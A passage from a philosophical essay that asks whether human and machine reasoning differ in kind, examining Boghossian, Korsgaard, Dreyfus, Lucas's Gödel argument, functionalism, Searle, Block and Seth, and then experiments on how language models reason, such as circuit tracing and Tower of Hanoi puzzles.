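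The claim that nothing new can count as a belief unless it changes the parameters is the weak point. A person with severe amnesia may form no lasting beliefs and still follow an argument while it goes on. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgments as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs, so it is unclear why a judgment that lasts only as long as a conversation couldn't move a model. They also admit that it doesn't look much like association when a model, told in conversation that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, works out that 4 goes with 9. They don't discuss chains of thought.

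Gottlieb and colleagues are more convincing against a stronger claim, by the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, that language models don't think at all. Stoljar and Zhang argue that a thinking model would be rational, meaning that most of its inferences would be correct. But its beliefs, they say, would be about patterns of words, which don't support conclusions about the world, so it would not be rational. Gottlieb and colleagues answer that a bad inference is still an inference, just as a pupil whose inference is marked wrong has still made one.

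Some of this dispute is about words. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) proposes that we stop debating whether models "reason" and instead describe what they do as inference under uncertainty, which researchers can measure. But this is inference in the statistical sense, so it leaves open whether a model ever takes one thing to support another.

It would be hard to find this out by asking the model. Boghossian points out that people can always put "so" or "therefore" before a conclusion, and he thinks these words express the taking. Language models write both words all the time. But he also argues that what makes a reason yours is that the taking brought about your conclusion, and that being ready to cite the reason may only be good evidence of this. Whether the taking brought about a model's conclusion depends on what happens inside the network, and the model's own account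 can't settle it.

### Stepping back from an impulse

Immanuel Kant held that an inclination leads a rational being to act only if the person accepts it as something to act on. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who works in Kant's tradition, bases this on self-consciousness. Someone who is irritated with a colleague and feels like shouting can notice the feeling and ask whether it is any reason to shout. The strength of the feeling doesn't settle the question, so the person needs some principle for deciding, and acts on that. The same holds for belief, since people can ask whether the way things look is a reason to think they are that way.

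Matthew Boyle, a philosopher who has written on Kant and self-consciousness, holds that the ability to ask for reasons changes every other capacity a person has. He calls this the transformative view. He rejects the additive view, on which the ability is an extra layer on top of perceptions and desires much like those of other animals. On his view, human seeing and wanting belong to a creature that can ask whether to trust them. This strengthens the argument, because it would also cover the judgments in Siegel's examples. You didn't step back before thinking that the clerk was kind, but you could have questioned that thought.

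One objection to Boyle is that babies see and want things long before they can question what they see or want. Boyle can reply that we understand a baby's capacities by what they are developing into. Even if that works for babies, it gives little guidance about machines, which have no natural course of growth.

Philip Pettit, whose account of domination the four-step argument borrows, once made a similar distinction between people and robots. In a 2007 passage that Boghossian quotes, Pettit imagines a robot that has beliefs but can't think about the propositions it believes. It can't ask itself whether two of them are consistent and then investigate because it wants to get the answer right. Pettit concludes that such a robot cannot reason.

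A language model isn't obviously like Pettit's robot, because its chain of thought may include a claim, a question about whether the claim follows, and then a correction. The same process of picking tokens produces both the claim and the doubt, but that can't disqualify the machine, since a person's first and second thoughts also come from the same brain.

It's more worrying that a system can correct itself without questioning anything. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith describes how the piping plover, a shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. If it learns that a particular animal is harmless, it stops pretending. Kornblith calls this reasoning. Boghossian disagrees, arguing that responding to information in this way is not yet treating it as a reason. A model that revises its answer could also be responding to information without treating it as a reason.

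Boghossian's dispute with the philosopher Mark Richard suggests how to decide. Richard describes someone who finds that a light won't go on, and it suddenly occurs to them that they must have pulled the wire out while changing the bulb. Richard says that people are responsible for such thoughts because they can check them and then keep or reject them. Boghossian replies that the checking has to be full reasoning, in which the thinker takes one thing to support another. If so, Korsgaard's argument, applied to machines, depends on Boghossian's. A line of text such as "wait, that can't be right" amounts to stepping back if and only if the model takes the flaw to be a reason for changing its answer.

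Stepping back from an *impulse* may take something more. Korsgaard argues that people who decide irritation is no reason to shout are also deciding what sort of person to be, and must then live as that person. A language model's resolution normally lasts only as long as the conversation, and the same parameters may produce the opposite resolution in the next one. This difference is real but may not be permanent, since developers can give a model memory and train it to hold the same values in every conversation.

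The order of a machine's training does not show whether Boyle's view counts against it. Developers first train a network to predict text and only later train it to check its work, which resembles the additive view. But the later training adjusts the same parameters that the network uses for everything else, so it may also change the earlier abilities, perhaps transforming them in Boyle's sense.

### A body, needs and a shared life

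Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who began criticizing AI research in the 1960s, thought that people mostly get by without stepping back to reflect. He followed the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who pointed out that a carpenter at work is not usually thinking about the hammer. Dreyfus held that understanding a situation mostly means seeing what is important in it, and that people can do this because they have bodies that get tired and hungry, skills they have practiced, and a way of life they grew up sharing with others. Weizenbaum's point about socialization is similar.

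Dreyfus added that nobody can write this understanding down as facts and rules. A rule is useless without a sense of when it applies, and if you turn that sense into another rule, the new rule has the same problem. Achilles faces a similar regress in Lewis Carroll's dialogue. The computers Dreyfus was criticizing had only facts and rules from their programmers, so he concluded that they could not understand situations as people do.

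That was a good argument against those programs. Dreyfus saw early on that this part of his criticism did not apply to neural networks, because they learn from examples. But he thought a network would draw the same lessons from its examples as a person only if it had similar needs and a similar body. Any set of examples resembles a new case in countless ways, and our needs help decide which resemblances we notice.

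Language models test this in a way he did not expect, because they learn from human writing, which is full of evidence about what matters to beings with bodies, such as complaints about spilled coffee. Zhang (2024), in *Should We Fear Large Language Models?*, even sees parallels between the statistical patterns among words in these models and two attitudes that Heidegger described, the practical attitude of someone using a thing and the scientific attitude of someone studying it. That seems too generous, because the patterns are a record of people's practical dealings, and a record can leave out what everyone already knows by touch, such as how hard to grip an egg.

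Machines can pick up some of that by acting. A language model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is learning from consequences. What it learns lasts only as long as the text does, but reinforcement learning can make it permanent. A robot can learn the same way by handling eggs. So the part of Dreyfus's argument about *knowledge* gets weaker as machines read and do more.

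Still, nothing seems to be at stake for the machine. A low score changes its parameters, but it doesn't go hungry. People often reason well about stakes they don't share, as when a healthy young doctor gives good advice to a dying patient. But the doctor will die too, and has some idea of what the patient stands to lose. Dreyfus's defenders can also say that people don't always know what is at stake before they start to reason. Someone choosing between a job abroad and staying near an elderly parent may find out how much each matters only in the course of deciding. It is hard to see how a being to which nothing mattered could find this out on its own behalf, though it could still help the person do so, and might well help better than most friends.

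### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to settle the question with a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, so exact that a machine could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent system that can do a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.

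Gödel showed how to build one, a statement *G* that amounts roughly to "this statement cannot be proved in this system". If the system could prove *G*, then *G* would be false, and a consistent system of this sort can't prove a falsehood about what it can prove. So the system can't prove *G*, which means that *G* is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from this that minds are not machines:

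1. Every machine is a formal system in physical form.
2. So for every consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a statement that it cannot produce as true.
3. We can see that this statement is true.
4. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas (2003) recalled in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that he wrote the paper in the wake of Turing's 1950 article, to show that minds are not Turing machines, the idealized computers of mathematics. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that if he was right, nobody could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. The physicist Roger Penrose has defended a similar argument since 1989.

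The problem is in step 3. We can see that *if* the system is consistent, *G* is true, but the machine can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, we have to know that the system is consistent. We may know this for a simple system, but Lucas needs us to know it for every machine, including one that can prove everything in mathematics that a person can. Suppose you were shown such a machine and told that it matched your own powers exactly. To outdo it, you would have to establish that it was consistent, which would amount to establishing that you are. Gödel's second theorem says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if you are such a machine, you can't do this, and Lucas can't assume that you can without assuming that you aren't one. Krajewski (2020) holds that Gödel's theorems imply instead that we cannot prove our own consistency.

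Lucas recognized that people contradict themselves. He argued that these are slips, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything, including that 2 + 2 = 5. But one can build a machine that stops and revises its assumptions when it finds a contradiction. And even a person whose underlying reasoning is consistent may have no way of knowing that it is. Frege thought the axioms of his system were sound until 1902, when Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

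Raatikainen lists many logicians and philosophers who consider arguments like Lucas's flawed, beginning with Gödel and Turing. According to Koellner, Gödel concluded from his theorems only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve. Gödel hoped that the first was true, but he didn't think he had proved it.

### How deep each difference would go

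A difference can be radical in Adler's sense and still be temporary. Adding horsepower will never make a car float, so no threshold in engine power explains the difference between cars and boats. But people have built cars that float. Similarly, more training might never give a present-day model some human ability, but a different design might.

Boghossian's argument may show either a superficial or a radical difference. If a network starts taking premises to support conclusions once it has had enough training, the difference is superficial. If it would need a different design, the difference is radical by Adler's definition, but only for machines that lack that design. To cover every possible machine, one would have to show that no arrangement of parts could amount to taking. Boghossian's difficulties in saying what taking is are not strong evidence for that, and his reason for excluding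 machines, that we don't hold them responsible, concerns only how we treat them now.

Boyle thinks reason makes humans radically different from other animals, rather than giving them more of something other animals also have. But he draws the line between beings that can ask for reasons and beings that can't. Kant, too, was writing about all rational beings, not only humans. A machine that could step back from its impulses would be on our side of the line, so the argument applies only to machines that can't. Whether it applies to present language models depends on whether they can take one thing to support another.

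The difference that remains from Dreyfus's argument also looks radical, since no amount of text will make a model need anything. It applies to current language models, but not to a future machine with a vulnerable body that grew up among people. No machine could have a *human* childhood, but, as with Weizenbaum's point, that alone doesn't show a difference in reasoning.

If Lucas's argument worked, it would show that people differ radically from every possible machine that runs on formal rules, regardless of its size or how it learned. A permanent ban on machines dominating people needs a difference that covers all such machines. Since the argument fails, a defender of the ban must find that difference in one of the other three arguments, and which machines those rule out depends on what engineers manage to build.

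## The functionalist objection

Functionalists object to the Difference premise on grounds that do not depend on how any particular machine works. They hold that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its links to other mental states, not by what it is made of. If they are right, a machine whose inner states played the same roles as ours would reason as we do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the view with pain. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, which tends to make a creature believe that something is wrong with its body, want the pain to end, and wince or moan unless a stronger desire prevents it. In humans, activity in certain nerve fibers may fill this role. A Martian or an android can also be in pain if something else in it fills the same role.

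Functionalists define mental states together, because what a belief makes people do depends on what else they believe and want. Someone who believes that it is going to rain may leave the umbrella at home because they enjoy singing in the rain. Such cases are a problem for behaviorists, whom functionalists hoped to improve on, because behaviorists tried to define each mental state by behavior alone. Functionalists can treat reasoning the same way they treat belief. The person in Boghossian's example, who recalls last night's rain and concludes that the streets are wet, will put on boots, expect puddles, and give up the conclusion on learning that the rain fell only in the next town. For a functionalist, any state with all those connections is the conclusion that the streets are wet.

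### From octopuses to silicon

The main argument for functionalism is multiple realizability, the idea that the same mental state can occur in differently built bodies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced it in 1967 against theorists who held that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, though their brains are very different. If pain were one kind of brain state, all of them would have to share it, and so would any extraterrestrial that could feel pain. Putnam thought this very unlikely. The theory would be refuted if an octopus and a mammal shared even one mental state, such as hunger, without sharing the brain state.

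Critics replied that the shared brain state might exist after all. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* notes that if all examples of memory are alike, they may have some physical or neural property in common. Putnam's animals do all think with nerve cells. So even if he was right about them, this shows only that a mind can have more than one kind of brain, and a computer might still be unable to support a mind.

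Functionalists often extend their argument from octopuses to silicon with a thought experiment about replacing neurons. Surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that give exactly the same outputs, so the person behaves as before. The first replacement seems unlikely to affect the person's mind, and no later one looks more important than the first. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, discusses the experiment as an argument about consciousness and doesn't accept it. But it also works as an argument about reasoning, perhaps better, because we can tell from what someone does whether they still reason well.

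The objection to the Difference premise then goes like this:

1. What makes a state a piece of reasoning is the role it plays.
2. States in a machine could play the same roles as the states involved in human reasoning.
3. So a machine could reason as people do.
4. So human and machine reasoning don't differ in kind merely because one happens in a person and the other in a machine.

The objection is about what a machine *could* do. If it is sound, no difference in reasoning separates humans from every possible machine, so such differences can't justify a permanent ban. Someone who claims only that present machines reason differently from people can accept all four steps. A cell-by-cell silicon copy of a human brain is very different from a language model, so the neuron experiment gives no reason to think that language models reason as we do.

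### Same answers, same procedure, same make-up

Whether two reasoners count as the same depends on the level at which we compare them. David Marr, a British neuroscientist, distinguished three levels for studying anything that processes information, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to present-day AI. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution is. The algorithmic level concerns the steps it takes and how it represents information. The implementation level concerns how the physical system carries out those steps. Marr's own example was a cash register. It solves the problem of addition, which is why the total doesn't depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the shopping. A register with gears and a register with a chip can both solve that problem.

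*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) uses two standard methods for sorting a list, bubble sort and merge sort, to separate the first two levels. For example, two devices might each have to sort four numbered cards that arrive in the order 4, 1, 3, 2.

The bubble-sort device goes along the row from left to right, compares each card with the next, and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Its first trip gives 1, 3, 2, 4. The second trip gives 1, 2, 3, 4. On the third trip it finds nothing to swap, so it stops after nine comparisons in total.

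The merge-sort device splits the row into two pairs and puts each pair in order, which gives 1, 4 and 2, 3. It then merges the pairs by repeatedly comparing their lowest remaining cards and taking the lower one. It takes the 1, then the 2, then the 3, which leaves the 4. The device makes five comparisons in total.

Anyone who saw only the finished rows could not tell the devices apart. But with 1,000 cards, the bubble-sort device may need as many as 999,000 comparisons, while the merge-sort device never needs more than 9,000. If the cards are already in order, the bubble-sort device finishes after 999 comparisons, and the merge-sort device still makes about 4,900. The devices also differ in what they leave behind if the power goes out. After the bubble-sort device's first trip, the highest card is certainly in its place. Just before the merge-sort device's last merge, the cards are in two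 sorted halves, and there is no way to know where any card will end up. People who depend on one of these devices therefore have reason to care which it is.

A system's procedure and its physical make-up can vary independently. Two identical laptops can run different sorting procedures and produce the same answers. A laptop and a clerk with a box of index cards can both use bubble sort, following the same steps despite being physically very different.

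A functionalist will say that the clerk and the laptop sort in the same way, so functionalism rules out any difference in kind based on material alone. Functionalists disagree about the two laptops, as a thought experiment of Ned Block's shows. In Pelczar's version, from *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, engineers take out your brain and connect your body by radio to a computer with an enormous workbook of spreadsheets. The first column of each sheet lists possible states of your senses, the second gives the movement your body should make in response, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. The entries are so accurate that your body does exactly what it would have done if your brain were still controlling it.

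Pelczar defends input-output functionalism, on which a system with the same inputs and outputs as your brain has the same thoughts, whatever happens in between. On the more common view, which he calls mainstream functionalism, the wiring in between matters and the workbook has no mind. If Pelczar is right, the Difference premise must be false of any machine that matches a human brain in its inputs and outputs. On the mainstream view, the premise could be true of such a machine, because the machine might look up its answers.

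Functionalism doesn't by itself refute the Difference premise, because human and machine reasoning could still be organized differently. Whether they are, in present machines, is a question for experiments. Whether a machine shares our mental states also depends on how strict a functionalist is. Psychofunctionalists, who define mental states by the roles that scientific psychology discovers, may deny that a machine has our mental states if only the rough pattern of causes matches. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) draws this contrast for language agents, which are language models that store their memories and plans as sentences. A psychofunctionalist might deny that these agents have beliefs and desires, while functionalists who go by common sense would probably accept that they do, since the stored sentences guide what the agent does much as beliefs do.

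Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, call the strictest standard for comparing reasoners hard equivalence. Two systems meet it only if they follow the same steps using the same basic operations. A brain and a language model don't, but two people don't always follow the same steps either. One card player sorts a hand by suit and then by rank, while another slots in each card as it comes, and nobody thinks that they differ in kind as reasoners. A defender of the Difference premise therefore needs a standard that all people meet and machines don't. Richardson and colleagues propose a middle standard with seven features, including making and revising attempts, handling uncertainty and being answerable to others. They judge that current AI agents carry out some of these features and merely display others. But they also suggest how engineers could build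 the missing features, so their standard doesn't make the difference permanent.

A difference in procedure can be radical in Adler's sense and still be temporary. For example, running bubble sort faster doesn't turn it into merge sort, but a programmer can replace one with the other in a few minutes.

### Searle's Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules for them and passes back other shapes, which are sensible answers to the questions. The man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle's broader conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese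 Room Argument*, was that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

The best-known answer is the systems reply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, it holds that the story makes us look for understanding in the wrong place. The man is one part of a system that also contains the rule book and the slips, and nobody expects one part of a brain to understand Chinese by itself. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

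This answer assumes that any understanding in the man's head must be his. A defender of the systems reply can deny that. If the man is asked in English what the last story was about, he has no idea, but if he is asked in Chinese, the answer that comes back is a good summary. Perhaps there are now two minds in one head, which is strange to believe, but the case is strange too. The thought experiment does show that whoever carries out the steps need not understand them, but not that the whole system fails to understand. The systems reply, however, gives no independent reason to think that the system does understand.

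Searle's argument is about understanding, and whether it extends to reasoning depends on what reasoning requires. A person can reason about things without understanding much about them. You can see that if all blorps are frim, and Max is a blorp, then Max is frim, without knowing what a blorp is. But you do have to understand "all" and "if", and the man doesn't know which of his symbols have those meanings, so he can't take the premises on a slip to support the conclusion he passes back. If Boghossian's Taking Condition, which requires this of inference, is correct, then the man isn't inferring anything in Chinese, and neither is anything else in the room unless the systems reply works. Searle's argument would then give the Difference premise the support it needs. But if reliably moving from good premises to the conclusions they support is enough for inference, the room reasons well.

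Even in the first case, the difference wouldn't apply to every machine. Searle thought that brains are machines of a sort, and that something else with the same causal powers could think. His argument applies to machines whose only basis for thinking would be running a program, which include nearly all the machines that anyone now worries about.

### Block's nation

Block's other thought experiment, in *The China Brain* (1978), concerns consciousness. Block imagines a body like yours with a hollow head full of little men. Signals from the senses turn on lights, buttons move the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the system's current state. One man's job is to wait until the card shows a G and the light for input 17 comes on, then press output button 191 and change the card to an M. Each of the others has a similar job, and together they carry out a complete table of instructions describing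 how you work. Block then replaces the little men with the billion people of China, who have two-way radios and read the current state from satellites. For an hour, they run an artificial body exactly as your brain would.

Functionalists seem committed to saying that this system has your mental states. Block finds that absurd, especially for feelings, because he sees no reason to think there is anything it is like to be such a system. One reply is that a lump of gray tissue also seems unlikely to have feelings. Block answers that we know from our own case that brains can have them, but we have no such knowledge about nations. The artificial body's winces don't help show that the system has feelings, since its designers meant it to copy our winces.

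Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that a billion people would be far too few. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, gives their figure as at least 10^30,000,000. The number is so large because the table needs a separate line for each total state. A hundred million light-sensitive cells, each either on or off, have about that many combinations, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. So we may learn little from our reaction to a billion people with radios about any system that could do the job. Block's defenders can change the story and ask each person to imitate one nerve cell, which would take about 86 billion people, around ten times as many as are alive. That is still easy enough to imagine, and the doubt about whether the system has feelings returns.

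The doubt is much weaker for reasoning. If someone asks the artificial body how many buses a school needs, and the nation's button-pressing produces the right answer through the right intermediate steps, it isn't absurd to say that the system worked it out. A big company calculates its taxes each year even though no employee follows the whole calculation. The comparison is imperfect, because the employees understand their own parts of the calculation and Block's citizens don't know what their buttons mean. But that difference raises Searle's question about understanding again, and Block's point about feelings adds nothing to it.

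### Seth's biological naturalism

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, holds that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be. He calls this view biological naturalism, a name Searle had used for a slightly different one. In *Evidencing Biological Naturalism*, the philosopher of neuroscience Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) summarizes Block's recent work and describes the debate as being about whether consciousness depends on a computational role or on the material that fills that role.

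Seth argues that nobody could carry out the neuron experiment. Nerve cells do more than pass signals along wires. Some release nitric oxide, which spreads freely through cell membranes, so silicon substitutes would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some of the electrical spikes we think of as a neuron's messages also protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals. It is therefore hard to separate what a brain does from what keeps it alive, whereas engineers design computers so that the same software will run on different hardware.

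Seth also argues that simulating a thing usually doesn't produce it. For example, nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts the weather. His own proposal starts from the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting errors in those predictions. He extends this theory to the body's internal state, and so to emotion, and then to single cells, which must keep regulating and rebuilding themselves to exist.

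Even sympathetic readers disputed Seth's proposal in the replies that the journal invited. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes biological naturalism but thinks prediction is the wrong basis for it. A male funnel-web spider can avoid surprises for years by staying in his den, but he must leave it to mate. A coral that releases its eggs and sperm into the sea at the right moment never finds out whether it succeeded. Godfrey-Smith argues that animals act to get things done, and often not to make their sensations more predictable.

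Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth picks out aren't unique to living things. Engineers are already building chips with continuous dynamics and AI systems that work by prediction. On Kleiner's view, biological naturalists must therefore either count some future machines as alive or keep retreating to whatever machines can't yet do. Other replies are more hostile. *Diverse Intelligence* argues that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what conscious things can be made of, and *Steam-engine naturalism* objects to Seth's use of prediction to rule out artificial consciousness.

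In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel separates two versions of biological naturalism, which bear differently on the Difference premise. On the first, consciousness needs some broad ability that life makes possible and computers can't achieve. Such an ability could make a difference to reasoning, but somebody would have to name it and show that computers can't have it. On the second, a computer could match a conscious animal in everything the animal does, including learning and planning, and still feel nothing. Schwitzgebel thinks this version needs an argument too, since it makes consciousness oddly irrelevant to psychology. Even if it is true, it gives no support to the claim that human and machine reasoning differ.

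Seth himself counts reasoning as part of intelligence, which he takes to be about what a system can do. He allows that a good enough simulation of intelligence may be real intelligence, just as a computer that simulates chess moves is playing chess. He suggests only as a speculation that some biological forms of intelligence may never be possible to simulate.

### Whether the argument needs more than reasoning

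A defender of the four-step argument could base it on consciousness instead of reasoning. If only living things can be conscious, this difference would separate humans from every ordinary computer, however clever, which none of the differences in procedure could do. But the argument would then depend on a very uncertain claim. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report that Seth co-wrote, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) calculated the probability that current language models are conscious under different assumptions. The results ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, and they warn that even this range only shows how much depends on the assumptions.

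The second step would also have to become the claim that people lose their personhood when something without feelings dominates them, which differs from the Personhood premise. A machine built from living cells might be conscious and yet reason in ways no human could follow, and the revised argument would fail to rule out domination by such a machine.

Understanding is a more natural replacement, and it would bring the argument close to Buchanan's summary of Weizenbaum. People resent decisions by someone who doesn't know what their lives are like. But the republican definition of domination concerns power and who controls it, so a master who understands his servants perfectly can still dominate them, perhaps more thoroughly because he knows what they fear.

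## What experiments show about how people and AI models reason

Under functionalism, experiments must determine whether people and current machines organize their reasoning in the same way. Nearly all of these experiments concern language models, and their results become outdated quickly. Newer models have replaced those studied in mid-2025, so findings from that time are better evidence of how those models reasoned than of what machines can't do.

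### Do models follow the steps people follow?

Like the two sorting devices, a person and a model can reach the same answer by different procedures, so the answer alone won't show which procedure was used. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Single units in a network tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the first. Its parts, which they call features, often respond to something a person can recognize, such as the state of Texas or numbers ending in 6. For each question, they traced which features had raised or lowered which others, then checked the result by turning features up or down in the original model.

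When the researchers gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it filled in "Austin". Features for Texas were active in between, which suggests that the model was not just recalling a memorized answer. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So its answer passed through an intermediate step, as a person's would, although the researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Two associations in a row would look much the same, so the experiment does not settle whether the model infers in Boghossian's sense.

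The model adds 36 and 59 in a less familiar way, with two calculations running side by side. In the rough one, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for a sum near 92. The other is exact but covers only the last digits, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Only one number between about 88 and 97 ends in 5, so the model answers 95.

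Schoolchildren learn to start from the right, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The two methods overlap, because the model, like many people, has memorized the sums of one-digit numbers. The model also uses its method in many contexts where nobody taught it to. The same last-digit feature is active when the model predicts the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year equals the volume number plus 1,959. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

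These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares longer stretches of reasoning. The researchers wrote 30 problems that need no expertise: ten well-defined story problems, ten that asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended cases. They collected 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud and 450 chains of thought, one from each of 15 models on each problem. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored every transcript for 28 elements of reasoning that psychologists have described, such as splitting a problem into parts, working backward from the goal and checking a step.

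Every element of reasoning that people used also appeared in the models' chains of thought, but with different frequency and timing. After adjusting for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more frequent in the models. People more often considered their circumstances and their own abilities, sometimes remarking that they were no good at this sort of problem. One problem concerned a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. A person and the model Olmo-3-7B both concluded that the two friends had different styles of communication, but the person reached this conclusion partly by asking why the delay hurt, while the model analyzed the situation as an outside observer.

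The gap between people and models widened on open-ended problems. People considered their goals and their own limits slightly more on these problems than on well-defined ones, while the models did so less. The models also checked their work much less when there was no answer to recompute. Li and colleagues suggest that this comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards checking when it helps the model get the answer right.

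The study has some weak points. Most of the models were small, and none was among the strongest of its time. People thinking aloud skip well-practiced steps, which would make the models' reasoning look denser by comparison than it is. A language model may also be better at spotting an element of reasoning in another model's tidy prose than in a transcript of someone's speech.

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing single steps. The researchers had models continue the spoken thoughts of students working with a computer tutor, then measured how similar each continuation was to what the student said next. They found the models too coherent, too wordy and too confident. This agrees with Li and colleagues' findings, though imitating a beginner is a different task from solving the problem oneself.

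Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist who works on machine learning, had proposed a more basic difference well before these experiments. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, compared how fast something can compute with how fast it can pass on the results. He called the ratio its embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power / communication rate

| | Desktop computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
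| Computing power (calculations per second) | about 10 billion | perhaps a billion billion |
| Communication rate (bits per second) | about 1 billion | about 100 |
| Embodiment factor | about 10 | about 10^16 |

According to Lawrence, people can share only a tiny fraction of what their brains work out, so they have to put a lot of thought into guessing what others know and feel. He describes someone who comes home, finds their partner grieving for her mother, and puts the kettle on without a word, and the partner understands everything from that. Computers can share nearly everything they work out, so they have not needed to model one another in this way.

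In his lecture notes *R255*, Lawrence converts the factor into the time needed to communicate one second of computing. A computer needs about 20 minutes. A person needs 5 billion years according to his table and 15 billion according to his text, while dividing his figures gives about one billion if each calculation yields one bit. These differences hardly matter when the gap between computer and person is so large. A more serious doubt is that the brain figure estimates the computing needed to *simulate* a brain, and nobody knows how much of that is thinking. Lawrence (2026) was still showing audiences the table in July 2026.

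Language models also complicate the comparison. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, with two calculations per parameter, and picks from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. It performs 200 billion calculations to produce at most 17 bits, so its embodiment factor is about 10^10. By this measure, such a model is much more like a person than like Lawrence's desktop computer. But engineers can copy everything it has learned to another machine, which no teacher can do with a pupil. Lawrence also thought that a computer could not understand the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", but present models readily explain that the baby probably died.

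### Do they fail in the same places?

Two reasoners who work in the same way should tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple studied how models fail by giving them puzzles that could be made steadily harder without changing the rules. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

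The models had to list every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks and began to fail at eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine. As the puzzles became too hard, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they had room for longer ones. Putting the correct procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to reason.

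Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, more than five pairs can never get across, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures. They have since dropped these cases but note that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

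Lawsen also argued that the models had abandoned the long lists of moves because of their length. He asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all got it right, although he ran only a few trials. But length can't be the whole explanation. Lawsen himself estimated that the models had room to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 of about 1,000.

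Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They split the Tower of Hanoi into stages so that the model wrote only a few moves at a time, but it still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often got stuck moving the same disks back and forth. Gemini reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

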